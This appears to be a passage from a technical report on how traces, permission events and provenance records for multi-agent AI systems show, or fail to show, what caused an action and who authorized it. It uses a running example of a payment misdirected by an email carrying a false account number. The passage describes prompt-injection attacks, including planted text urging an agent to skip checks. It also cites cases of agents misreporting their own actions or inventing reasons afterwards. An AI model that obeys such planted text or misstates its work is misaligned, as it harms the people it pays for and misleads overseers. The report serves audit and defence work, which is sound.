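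`config` is harder to interpret. It can mean that company policy allowed the tool, that the user's own settings did, or that Claude Code considers the tool inherently safe. It can also reflect the user's answer to an earlier prompt. If Maya had chosen "Yes, and don't ask again" for a payment in November, that event would have the source `user_permanent`, and the December payment would have `config`, even though she hadn't approved that specific payment. According to Anthropic, no field in the event identifies the rule or setting that refused a call, and `source` doesn't show which kind of setting matched.

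Sometimes `config` means an AI model made the decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews tool calls, and since version 2.1.301 the event has included its verdict. The ordinary verdicts are "allow" and "block". Two others mean Claude Code refused the call because it got no usable answer from the classifier. If the classifier fails partway through a check, the event can still contain "block", so a technical fault may look like a judgment that the call was unsafe.

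The same value can also mean different things in different kinds of session. In the Agent SDK, `user_permanent` covers the user's original answer and every later call that matches the saved rule, so ten payments marked `user_permanent` don't show that anyone answered ten questions.

Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded `user_reject` when the permission request itself failed, for example because a program returned an invalid answer, so this value in older records doesn't always mean the user refused. The name of the `blocked_on_user` span can also mislead, because the span measures the wait for a decision whose source can be `config` or `hook`.

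A permission decision can also rewrite a tool call's arguments before the tool runs, so an approved call may differ from the original request. To check whether this happened with Maya's payment, an investigator would need the arguments from before and after the decision.

Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could record more about the reasons for decisions by sending a `safety_event`. For some decisions, this event identified whether a rule came from company policy, the user's settings or the project's settings. It could also show whether an approval was for one call or the whole session. Version 2.1.312 removed the event. Anthropic now directs users to `tool_decision` but acknowledges that it doesn't always show which check refused a call.

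Codex has a simpler event with the same name. Its source is `config` or `user`, and its decision is `approved`, `approved_for_session`, `denied` or `abort`. The decision therefore shows whether an approval applied once or for the session.

Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, has an event that allows or denies a waiting tool call. The event must include the call's identifier, so an investigator can match the answer to the request. But a company's software could send this event without asking anyone, so "allow" doesn't prove that a person approved the call.

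Anthropic lists these Cowork events under "Human approval decisions", although they include actions that went ahead automatically under existing permissions. Maya's company shouldn't count all of them as human approvals in a report to its auditors.

### Anthropic's trace export

In October 2026 Anthropic added a way to get traces directly from the Claude Platform, its service for developers. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) covers Claude Managed Agents, its SDKs and the Messages API, which programs use to call its models. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature is in public beta and sends traces to monitoring tools developers already use. On 4 November Daws (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* that MLflow had become a supported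 destination.

Honeycomb says its traces use OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. Claude Code's traces use some of the same attributes, but their span names begin with `claude_code`. A company that uses both products has to convert one set of traces before it can search both together.

When Claude Code is tracing and calls Anthropic's API directly, it also sends trace context with each model request and records a link to Anthropic's trace.

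The choice of tool affects how much of a run the company can see. LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring product, can trace Claude Managed Agents through a wrapper around Anthropic's client library. LangChain warns that this wrapper records only a session's top-level events, because subagents' events arrive in a separate stream that the wrapper doesn't yet support. If Maya's agents ran this way, LangSmith would show the orchestrator's session but not the mail agent reading the email with the false account number.

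### Translating between conventions

Two conventions for tracing language models predate the names OpenTelemetry agreed on and are still in use. OpenInference comes from the monitoring company Arize, and OpenLLMetry is a set of instrumentation packages that extends OpenTelemetry.

OpenInference and OpenLLMetry differ from OpenTelemetry's conventions in names and defaults. OpenInference stores the messages sent to a model under names that begin with `llm.input_messages`, according to Agnost, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.input.messages`. The OpenLLMetry package for OpenAI's Agents SDK records prompts and model responses by default (Kleinman and Gazit, *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*), but OpenTelemetry makes recording them opt-in. A company that switches from OpenLLMetry to the newer conventions could therefore stop recording prompts unintentionally.

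How the developer built the agent also affects what these packages can record. According to Arize, if the developer wrote the agent's main loop by hand with Anthropic's basic SDK, OpenInference automatically records the model calls but not the tools that the loop runs. The trace of Maya's payment might then contain the model's request for `send_payment` but no span for the payment itself, unless the developer adds one.

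Companies can use OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives telemetry and can change it before it is stored, to rename fields. Renaming isn't always enough, because fields with similar names can measure different things. For example, Claude Code's count of input tokens leaves out tokens read from or written to a cache, while OpenTelemetry's count includes them, so Honeycomb's rules add the cache reads and cache writes to Claude Code's input count. Translation also can't recover a tool call or an approval that the original software didn't record.

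### The defaults side by side

The table shows what each system records by default. If a system exports nothing by default, the table shows what it records once exporting is turned on.

| System | Recording at first | Link to the calling agent | Prompts and tool content | User identity | Recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | On, sent to OpenAI | Nested spans, with one for each handoff | Kept by the OpenLLMetry package | Developer can add one through OpenInference | Guardrail results |
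| OpenAI's hosted agents | On | Subagent's span under the root agent's | Kept | No field listed | No field listed |
| Claude Code | Export off, local transcript kept | Subagent's spans under the tool call that started it | Left out of the export | Email and account, when available | Tool decisions and their source |
| Claude Agent SDK | Export off | Same as Claude Code | Left out of the export | The application's credential, unless the developer adds the user | Same as Claude Code |
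| Cowork | Export off until an administrator sets a destination | Events share the prompt's identifier | Left out in current versions | Email, or a separate user identifier on other providers' services | Same as Claude Code |
| LangGraph with OpenTelemetry | Off until the developer adds a package | Developer supplies the agents' names | Depends on the package | Depends on the package | Depends on the package |

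## Do the links in these records show what caused an action?

Suppose Maya's company kept everything, including the email, the prompts and the tool calls. The investigator still has to work out which of these caused the money to go to the wrong account. Traces and provenance graphs link steps, but most of these links mean something weaker than causation.

### Order, calls, data and causes

One step can come before another, call it, supply data to it, or make a difference to its result. All four relations occur in Maya's payment:

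| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Came before | The mail agent finished its search ten seconds before the payment agent started |
| Called | The orchestrator called the payment agent |
| Supplied data to | The email supplied the account number that the orchestrator put in the order |
| Made a difference to | With the right number in the email, the money would have reached the supplier |

A step often has one of these relations to an action but not another. The mail agent supplied the account number but never called the payment agent. A step can also supply data without affecting the outcome. If the orchestrator had read the email but taken the account number from the company's checked list, a different number in the email would not have changed the payment.

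An omission can also affect the outcome. If the orchestrator should have compared the number with the checked list and didn't, the missing check helps explain the loss, but a graph of what happened has no node for it.

The answer also depends on what the investigator wants to explain. If the orchestrator had not called the payment agent, no money would have gone out. The call therefore helps explain why there was a payment, but not why the money went to this account rather than the supplier's.

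### What each link means

| Link | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child spans | The parent's operation led to the child's, usually by calling it | Which data affected the child's result |
| Span link | The software's developer considered two operations causally related | How they are related, unless an attribute explains it |
| `used` | An activity began using an entity | Whether the entity affected anything the activity produced |
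| `wasDerivedFrom` | An earlier entity affected a later one in some way | How anyone established this, and whether the result would otherwise have been different |

In Maya's span tree, the path back from `send_payment` bypasses the mail agent. An investigator who treats calls as causes will probably blame the payment agent or the orchestrator, although both passed the number along correctly.

OpenTelemetry's specification describes linked spans as "causally related", but tracing libraries don't test whether they are. Developers add links based on what they know about the program. That works well for a batch of bank transfers, because the developer can see which requests the code combined. With a language model, the developer knows which text went into the prompt but not which part of it affected the answer.

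PROV defines this difference more carefully. An activity that uses one entity and then generates another is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from that paint. The earlier entity must also have had some influence on the later one. W3C doesn't define how to establish that influence, so a `wasDerivedFrom` statement is only as reliable as the method behind it. For a copied account number, software can compare the two strings, but it has no similarly simple test for whether the tone of the email led the orchestrator to skip a check.

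A `used` record can still rule out some causes. Under W3C's definition, an entity could not have affected an activity before the activity began using it. If the orchestrator first opened the checked list after the payment had gone out, the list cannot have affected the account number in the order. This reasoning works only if the recorded times are accurate and every use was recorded.

PROV can also separate a trigger from an input. The `wasStartedBy` relation connects an activity to its trigger, and W3C treats it as independent of `used`. For example, an email can start a discussion without being one of the documents discussed. PROV-AGENT's five relations do not include `wasStartedBy`, which could show whether a model's output triggered a tool call or only informed it.

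### Everything in the context window

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs affect which outputs. A language model takes in all the text in its context window at once, and any of it may influence the output. When the orchestrator prepared the order, its context might have included its standing instructions, Maya's request, the invoice and the mail agent's reply. A record that included every possible influence would link the order to all of them. If each message in a 30-message conversation may depend on every earlier one, the graph needs 435 links.

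Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose an architecture for investigating harm by groups of agents. They call this problem "dependency explosion", a term from computer forensics. To reduce the number of links, their design divides the context into segments by source and narrows the candidates in three stages:

1. Compare the wording and meaning of each segment with the output.
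2. Where investigators have access to the model's internals, estimate how much each segment contributed.
3. Remove a segment, run the model again and see whether the output changes.

Only the last stage provides evidence of a cause, while the others help investigators decide which segments to test. Comparing the wording would quickly pick out the email, since both it and the order contain 7731. But text can influence a model without leaving a recognizable trace in its output. A sentence such as "this is urgent, please skip the usual checks" might have changed what the orchestrator did, even though none of those words appear in the order.

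### PCAS

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep the large graph. Their system, PCAS, uses it to decide, before an action happens, whether to allow it.

PCAS adds a node to its graph for each message and tool result, with links to the events it depends on. When an agent proposes a tool call, PCAS follows the links backward and collects everything it reaches, called the "backward slice". It usually starts from the latest message in the agent's conversation. That message depends on earlier ones, including messages from other agents, so the slice can cover much of the run. A reference monitor then checks the slice against the company's rules. If the monitor refuses the call, it returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

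The rules are in a version of Datalog, a logic language that can follow chains of any length. Maya's company might write:

```
Denied(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "send_payment"),
    Current(id),
    Depends(id, source),
    FromEmail(source).
```

This rule denies a payment if the agent's current message depends on an email, however many steps lie between them. The company would have to define `FromEmail` itself. The rule would have stopped the payment to the false account, but also a payment to an account from the checked list if the orchestrator had read any email earlier in the conversation. PCAS allows exceptions for paths that pass through particular nodes, so the company could permit the payment if someone had verified the number on that path.

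Including too many links makes sense for this purpose, because an unnecessary link may lead PCAS to refuse a harmless payment, while a missing one could let a forbidden payment through. But the extra links make an investigator's job harder. The slice behind Maya's payment would contain the email and everything else the agents had read, with nothing to show which part mattered.

In tests on customer service tasks, PCAS raised the pass rate from 48 to 93 percent. In a separate test of prompt injection, every attack succeeded against agents without PCAS. These results show that the graph is good enough for enforcing rules, but not that its links are causes. In practice, the links that Palumbo and colleagues call "causal dependencies" mostly record what was in an agent's conversation when it acted.

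### Whether an agent's reasons can be recovered

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that saved states and traces also omit why the agent chose each action. In their main example, an agent investigates a database that has stopped accepting connections. The agent checks the listener, the program that receives connections. In one run, it does so because it is working through every layer of the system in order. In another, it does so because it has recognized "TNS" in an error message. The agent's reasons differ, but both runs contain the same tool call and result.

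They define a saved state as the message history, the framework's stored values and the tool calls. Reasoning provenance consists of what the agent intended, what it concluded from the result, how that changed its strategy, and which version of its plan it was following. They give three reasons why the reasoning is hard to recover from the state:

- Different intentions can lead to the same action.
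- A tool's raw output doesn't include the agent's interpretation of it.
- The agent may not write down how it changed its strategy, or may word it differently each time.

The claim is narrower than it first sounds. Vispute and Kadam assume that investigators have the full text of every model response, and they don't consider recovery logically impossible. They argue that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild the reasons in a standard form that allows comparison across runs. Their solution is the Agent Execution Record, in which the agent fills in fields for its reasoning at each step. For Maya's payment, the payment agent might write:

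```
intent:       pay the supplier's invoice
observation:  the order names account 7731
inference:    the orchestrator has already verified the account
```

An investigator would find this useful, because it points to a misunderstanding between the two agents about who was supposed to check the number.

The argument is strongest when the model wrote nothing about its reasons, because many intentions fit the same tool call and later analysis can't determine which one was real. It is weaker when the model did explain itself. Varied wording makes a thousand explanations harder to compare, but another language model could sort them into categories. Experiments would have to show how well this works, and Vispute and Kadam describe broader testing as ongoing work. Part of their conclusion also follows from requiring a standard form, which free text doesn't have.

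The more serious objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent might make up a coherent story afterward or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. They use this possibility to argue against extracting reasons from ordinary responses. But the same model fills in their fields, so asking for reasons in a structured form doesn't remove the problem. In both database runs, the agent might write that it checked the listener because connections were failing.

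Vispute and Kadam reply that medical notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported, and people still rely on them. They also propose that separate software log the agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and compare them with the agent's own record. In their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. The same comparison would catch a payment agent that claimed to have looked at the checked list but never opened it. Vispute and Kadam accept that it would not catch an agent that looked at the list and then chose the account for some other reason.

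HANSARD stores an agent's explanation in its graph as a document, with no causal links. That seems right for finding causes. If the payment agent writes that it trusted the orchestrator, the investigator has a hypothesis to test.

### Changing a step and running it again

The most direct way to test whether something made a difference is to change it and run the agents again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, expresses this as a subtraction:

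```
effect of an event = score of the original run − score of the run without that event
```

For Maya's payment, the investigator could put the supplier's real account number in a copy of the email, replace `send_payment` with a harmless imitation, and let the agents continue from there. One corrected run is weak evidence, because language models don't always give the same answer and the agents might have got it right the second time anyway. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.90 percent of them.

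*ReplayRCA* therefore compares runs with the changed action to runs that continue from the same point with the original action. The causal effect is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If the agents paid the right account in 18 of 20 runs with the corrected email and in 2 of 20 with the original, the effect would be 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly lets the model choose again at one step and measures how the range of outcomes changes. Its developer checked the method on synthetic cases with known causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that there were only two of these synthetic models, and that the results don't report how often a restored run repeats the original actions. That rate matters because a poor restoration can change the outcome by itself, for example if the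 mailbox has received new messages since the payment. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the quality of the restored context as a separate question to settle before looking for causes.

An exact copy of the prompt may not be enough to reproduce a model's output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the output can vary with the load on the server that runs the model. HANSARD would save the random seed, the sampling settings, the model's version and every tool response. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings lacks the tool responses, so it would not support this kind of test.

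Removing one event at a time can also miss a cause when there is a backup. Suppose a second mail agent would have searched the mailbox only if the first had failed. If the investigator removes the first agent, the second finds the same email and the payment still goes wrong. HANSARD keeps the second agent to its behavior in the original run, when it did nothing, so removing the first agent changes the outcome and reveals its contribution.

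If both mail agents had found the number, removing either would change nothing. For such cases Sardianos and colleagues propose an index:

```
ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all agents)
```

Here `v` is how much the probability of harm falls when the investigator removes the agents in question. A ρ near 1 means that the combination caused the harm and no single agent was decisive. In Maya's original run, removing any of the three agents would have prevented the payment, so ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. If two mail agents had both found the number, ρ would be (1 − (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)) / 1 = −1. It would still be negative because the orchestrator and the payment agent would each be decisive, so it would not show an investigator that either mail agent could have supplied the number alone. The paper proposes the index but doesn't test it on real failures.

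### Finding the responsible step from a log

Rerunning a task is often impossible or too expensive, so engineers usually look for the fault in the log. Several benchmarks test whether language models can do this.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent but only 14.2 percent for the step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that these figures average four test conditions. On the dataset's one hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77 percent.

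Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. But three experts assigned the labels by studying the logs, without correcting the mistakes and rerunning the systems. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels and discussed these until they agreed. A model's score on Who&When therefore measures agreement with expert judgment about causes.

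*TRAIL* (2025) instead requires a model to find and classify all the errors in a trace, including those that didn't cause the final failure. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), the dataset contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 841 labeled errors, or almost six per trace. *AgentCompass* (2025) reports that 575 of the dataset's 1,987 spans have at least one error. Because a typical trace contains several errors, finding one doesn't show that it caused the outcome.

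### Full and partial records

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably use those logs to find the cause of at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When. They built another dataset, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three agent systems. It includes each agent's full input and configuration, and the software needed to rerun the task.

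The paper's best method for reading a fixed trace used an agent that could look through it piece by piece. With the full trace, the method identified the responsible agent in 66 percent of cases and the decisive step in 30 percent, compared with 54 and 17 percent with outputs alone. The paper reports the gain for steps as 76 percent, which is a relative improvement. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised the accuracy for steps only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

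Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One. Accuracy was 8 percent for failures in the first third of a run and 52 percent for those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake often has no visible effect until something else fails. Maya's false account number, for example, had no visible effect until the supplier complained.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently from Who&When. If an agent was responsible for catching a mistake and failed to, that failure becomes the decisive step. Suppose the mail agent chose the wrong account number and the orchestrator, which was responsible for checking it, missed the error. The decisive step would be the mail agent's choice under Who&When's definition, but the orchestrator's missed check under TraceElephant's. Both descriptions fit the same events, so a company has to choose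 a definition before using software to find "the cause".

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs and 96 correct ones to study which parts of a record matter. In each faulty run, one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, such as the wrong customer order. Nothing fails until a later step has updated that record and a final check detects the error. Maya's payment went wrong in much the same way, but there was no final check.

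With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the original mistake in 97.2 percent of the faulty runs, while the weakest of the five models found it in 33.8 percent. Zhu and Pu then limited the record to fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still detected almost every failure, but none found the original mistake in more than 0.5 percent of cases. They nearly always picked the step where the damage became visible. In Maya's case, that would be `send_payment`.

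| Failures | Who looked for the step | Full record | Reduced record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | One model, reading the trace at once | 28% | 16%, outputs only |
| TraceElephant | An agent, searching the trace | 30% | 17%, outputs only |
| TelemetrySuffBench | Five models | 33.8–97.2% | At most 0.5%, OpenTelemetry-compatible fields |
| TraceElephant, tested by Zhu and Pu | Five models | 9.6–24.3% | 0%, content removed |

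The drop to 0.5 percent is most relevant to companies that keep OpenTelemetry's default settings. Zhu and Pu's version of the trace leaves out the content of the agents' decisions, some of which a company could record by turning on the opt-in fields for messages and tool arguments. The high scores come from artificial faults that all follow one pattern. On TraceElephant's real failures, the same models did much worse even with the full record.

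Zhu and Pu also removed one type of information at a time. Without the content of decisions, no model found the original step in any run. Without the table that connected references to records, accuracy ranged from 9.0 to 66.0 percent. Removing tool inputs and changes of state left accuracy at 81.2 percent or higher, and four of the five models did at least as well as before. For a payment, this suggests keeping the message in which the mail agent chose an account number, and its source, before adding more detail about the transfer.

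Some records fit more than one explanation. If Maya's company had lost the mail agent's reply, the investigator could not tell whether the mail agent had reported the wrong number or the orchestrator had miscopied the right one. Zhu and Pu tested models on such cases, using pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical to the model, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. In the harder version of the test, which kept as much other detail as possible, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin 12.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time.

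Telling the models to first rule out other explanations reduced the rate of these unsupported answers to zero for Claude Opus 5 and to 38.9 percent for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol too cautious. That model wrongly reported insufficient evidence in 34.0 percent of answerable cases, up from 24.3 percent.

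## Do the records show delegation, or only that one agent called another?

When one agent calls another, it hands over work but not necessarily authority. A trace records only the call. Two versions of Maya's payment show why an investigator can't infer from the call whether the agent also handed over authority.

In the first version, Maya permits a payment of up to 5,000 euros for this invoice. The orchestrator passes that permission on, and the payment agent's software presents a credential that covers only this invoice. In the second version, Maya makes the same request, but the payment agent has had its own credential since January, when the company's finance director approved payments of up to 50,000 euros. Its software presents that credential instead. Both versions produce this tree:

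```
invoke_agent orchestrator
  invoke_agent mail_agent
    execute_tool read_mailbox
  invoke_agent payment_agent
    execute_tool send_payment
      payment service: make transfer
```

The spans' fields match too:

| | Maya's authority | Standing credential |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of `send_payment` | Payment agent's span | Payment agent's span |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | `agent_5512` | `agent_5512` |
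| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Account 7731, 4,800 euros | Account 7731, 4,800 euros |
| Span status | Unset | Unset |
| `enduser.id`, if a developer adds it | `maya` | `maya` |
| Source of the authority (not in the trace) | Maya | Finance director |
| Limit on the credential (not in the trace) | 5,000 euros | 50,000 euros |

Turning on the opt-in fields wouldn't distinguish the two versions, because the payment agent receives the same instructions in both and its software keeps the credential out of the model's prompt. Similarly, in an example from Kubernetes' tracing proposal, the agent's request carries an access token in a header next to `traceparent`, but none of the example's span attributes identifies the token or its owner.

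OpenTelemetry's page on agent spans mentions an agent that might "complete a financial transaction on your behalf", but the conventions have no field for the person or organization the agent acts for. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish an agent's own identity, which comes from its configuration, such as its instructions and tools, from its delegated identity, which consists of what it may do for a particular principal. `gen_ai.agent.id` identifies the agent itself, so it stays the same when the agent acts for a different principal and its delegated identity changes.

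If the orchestrator had added a zero to the amount, the payment service would have refused 48,000 euros under Maya's authority but accepted it under the standing credential. The standing credential would also still work after Maya cancelled her request. And if she may approve only 5,000 euros herself, she could get the agent to make a larger payment. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

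### Why different delegations can leave identical traces

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for governing agents, notes that a trace can contain every call and still not show which actions fell under a particular delegation. It cites *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026), which states this as a formal result.

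Mishra and Sharad treat a delegation as a lasting permission that a principal gives an agent and that may cover work in several traces. Their proof uses five components:

- `E` is the set of recorded events, such as tool calls.
- `R_causal` contains the links between events, such as those from parent to child spans.
- `attr` contains each event's own details, such as the actor, action, resource and time.
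- `D` is the set of delegations.
- `R_auth` matches each delegation with the events that happened under it.

An investigator sees only the first three. Mishra and Sharad express this as a function that discards the rest:

```
F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)
```

They assume that nothing in `attr` reveals which delegation an event belongs to. They then take any two or more events and two delegations, and divide the events between the delegations in two different ways. Since `F` discards `R_auth`, both divisions produce the same telemetry, so nobody can tell from the telemetry which division is correct. The six spans in Maya's trace can be divided between two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation covers at least one span.

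This result follows almost directly from its assumption, since records can't reveal a delegation if none of their fields depend on it. It is still useful because it shows that recording more spans of the same kind, or analyzing them more cleverly, can't recover the missing information.

The result doesn't apply if some record depends on the delegation. For example, if the payment service logs which credential it received, an investigator can tell Maya's two versions apart. But if the agent uses one credential for everyone's requests, that log entry is the same in every case and the investigator can't use it to tell them apart.

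The short example that accompanies the proof doesn't work as written, because its two ways of assigning events to delegations are the same. In the example, an agent has two delegations and produces six events in two traces. One assignment gives the first delegation every event in trace A, and the other gives it every event in Drive, but the events in trace A are exactly the Drive events. Moving one of the other events into trace A would fix this, and the general proof doesn't depend on the example.

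In a later example, which does work, one agent produces five events in Docs and Slack within a short time, each in its own trace. Grouping the events by time suggests one task, grouping by tool suggests two, and grouping by trace suggests five.

### How often a trace matches a delegation

Mishra and Sharad also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to see how well an investigator could guess which events belonged together. They tested three kinds of work:

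| Work | Share of a delegation's events found by grouping by trace | Disconnected pieces per delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel subtasks in several tools | 6% | 35 |
| Several cooperating agents | 100% | 1 |
| Many retries | 4% | 55 |

The figures are medians. Grouping by trace did best with several agents because each delegation in this setup produced one connected trace. Mishra and Sharad consider that a coincidence and don't expect it to hold in general.

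A method that combined traces, sessions, time windows and user details found 100 percent of the events in the median case for all three kinds of work. This measure counts only missed events, so a method that put all of the company's payments into one group would also score 100 percent.

The simulation left 20 to 40 percent of events without trace identifiers and made many users' tasks overlap. Its figures show how badly grouping by trace can fail under those conditions, but not how often it fails in real companies.

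### The extra record

To remove the ambiguity, Mishra and Sharad would put a gateway between the agents and their tools. For each call, the gateway records an identifier for the delegation and ties it to a principal whose identity it has checked. The two versions of Maya's payment would then look different:

```
                       Maya's authority    standing credential
delegation_id          del_2093_b          del_jan_07
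delegation_parent_id   del_2093_a          none
principal.user_id      maya                finance_director
agent.agent_id         payment_agent       payment_agent
tool.name              payment_service     payment_service
action.semantic        invoke              invoke
```

If the gateway can't determine the delegation, it has to record that explicitly. An investigator can then tell a call with no known delegation from a call that someone forgot to log. In a small test, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 percent of calls.

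The proposed format has no field for a limit or an expiry date. The identifiers show that the agent used different permissions, but not that one allowed 5,000 euros and the other 50,000. The company would have to store those terms separately, under the same identifiers. The parent identifier is also optional, because a subagent can inherit its caller's delegation identifier. If it does, the record would not show whether the orchestrator had narrowed the limit from 5,000 to 4,800 euros before passing it on.

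### Calls without delegation, and delegation without calls

Some calls give the called agent no authority to act. The orchestrator might ask the payment agent only whether the company has already paid an invoice. The trace would contain an `invoke_agent payment_agent` span, just as it would for a request to pay. If the payment agent misunderstood and sent the money, the trace would look as if the orchestrator had requested the payment.

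An agent can also use standing authority when nobody has called it. If the payment agent checks for overdue invoices every Friday and pays them with the credential from January, its span is the root of the trace. The finance director authorized these payments, but an investigator can't trace that authority to a parent span because the root has none.

Some payments need authority from two principals. If the company requires both Maya and her manager to approve transfers to new accounts, the manager's approval may arrive through another app and start its own trace. A developer could link the approval to the payment's span, but a standard span link wouldn't show that the payment needed both approvals.

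A shared service account puts several people's delegations under one identity. Surapani and colleagues examine Amazon Bedrock Agents, where each agent runs under a service role, an account that holds permissions for software. Every call can be traced to the role, but not to the person who made the request. When one agent calls another, it uses the permissions that the company gave the role. No agent passes on part of the user's authority, although the trace looks as if each one does.

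Planted instructions are the hardest case to classify. In the attack on the invoice summary, the orchestrator called the finance subagent, which had a valid credential, but the user had allowed only reading. Mishra and Sharad's identifier would still link the payment to the user's delegation, because that delegation was in force when the agent acted. The identifier shows which delegation the agent was working under, but not whether it covered the action. To see that it didn't, an investigator has to compare the payment with the delegation's terms.

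### Whether PROV already records the chain

Surapani and colleagues see less of a gap, arguing that PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` relation "corresponds exactly to the delegation chain". A tool call is associated with a subagent, which acts on behalf of the orchestrator, which acts on behalf of a person. Following these links to the end gives the whole chain, so in their view recording provenance and reconstructing the chain of principals are the same operation.

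The argument has some force. A parent span can record only a call, but PROV has a separate relation for acting on someone's behalf, and it can describe Maya's two versions differently:

```
Maya's authority
  actedOnBehalfOf(payment_agent, orchestrator, send_payment)
  actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, maya, send_payment)

standing credential
  actedOnBehalfOf(payment_agent, finance_director, send_payment)
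```

But whoever writes these lines must already know which version happened. Software that generates an `actedOnBehalfOf` statement from every call would write the first pair in both cases, so the provenance record would be as ambiguous as the trace. Either set of statements is valid PROV, since PROV has no way to check them against the credential.

Following the delegation links can also produce a false chain. Suppose Maya asked the orchestrator to file invoices, and the orchestrator, on its own initiative, asked the payment agent to pay one. If the delegation statements omit the activities, following them connects the payment agent to Maya, although she delegated only the filing. W3C's rules don't combine delegation links this way, so Surapani and colleagues add that inference themselves.

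PROV has no standard fields for the limit, the expiry or proof of Maya's consent, so even true and complete PROV statements leave them out. With two approvers, PROV could record that the orchestrator acted for both Maya and her manager, but not whether the company required both approvals or just one.

Other parts of the same paper fit this narrower reading better. Surapani and colleagues say an audit log should contain the delegation chain, its scope and its period of validity, which they list separately from PROV's relations. If recording provenance already reconstructed the delegation, most of those entries would be redundant. They also rate groups of mechanisms against their requirements for authorization, and give provenance mechanisms "partial" for explicit delegation and "none" for ensuring that authority narrows at each step.

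Mishra and Sharad take a position between the two. They think their format could work as a specialized version of PROV, with each delegation as an object in the graph. But they think PROV lacks rules for who may create a delegation identifier, how subagents' delegations connect to the original one, and what a missing record means. So PROV can store the chain of delegations, but only if another part of the system has established it.

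### What custom attributes would have to contain

The gap is easy to close in principle, because OpenTelemetry allows custom attributes and baggage can carry a user's identifier from agent to agent. Mishra and Sharad's proof assumes that no attribute reveals the delegation, so adding one that does removes the problem. They accept that baggage could carry a delegation identifier, but call this an implementation technique that still needs rules about what the identifier means.

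The choice of attribute matters because some attributes, such as the `user.id` that Kubernetes' proposal puts in baggage, may not show whose authority an agent used. In Maya's case, the orchestrator would probably set `user.id` to `maya` at the start, and every later program would pass it on. The payment agent's calls would then carry her name in both versions, even the one where the agent used the finance director's authority.

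A delegation identifier would have the same weakness if the orchestrator set it once and the other agents copied it. The identifier has to come from a component that can detect which credential the agent uses, such as the gateway. Session or task identifiers can't replace it, because subagents may open their own sessions and a retry may start a new one.

The identifier also has to lead to the terms of the delegation. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which can serve as a checklist:

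| Type | Example | What the record needs besides the parties' names |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The orchestrator may do anything Maya may do | A statement that there are no restrictions |
| Scoped | It may pay this invoice, up to 5,000 euros | The action, the invoice, the amount and the currency |
| Conditional | It may pay only an account on the checked list | The condition, and whether it held at the time |
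| Depth-bounded | It may pass the task on once | The number of further steps allowed, and a link to the previous delegation |
| Temporal | It may pay until 6 p.m. | The start and end of the permission |
| Group | Maya and her manager must both approve | Who may approve, how many must, and who did |

Only full delegation comes close to fitting a plain `actedOnBehalfOf` statement, and even then a reader has to know that the absence of a limit means there was none. Maya's delegation combines several of the other types. Its record might contain:

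```
delegation_id       del_2093_b
parent              del_2093_a (Maya to orchestrator, 5,000 EUR)
from                orchestrator
to                  payment_agent
action              send_payment for invoice INV-2093
limit               4,800 EUR, one payment
condition           account is on the checked list
further delegation  not allowed
valid               2026-12-01, 10:00:30 to 10:15:00
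approved by         maya, through the parent delegation
```

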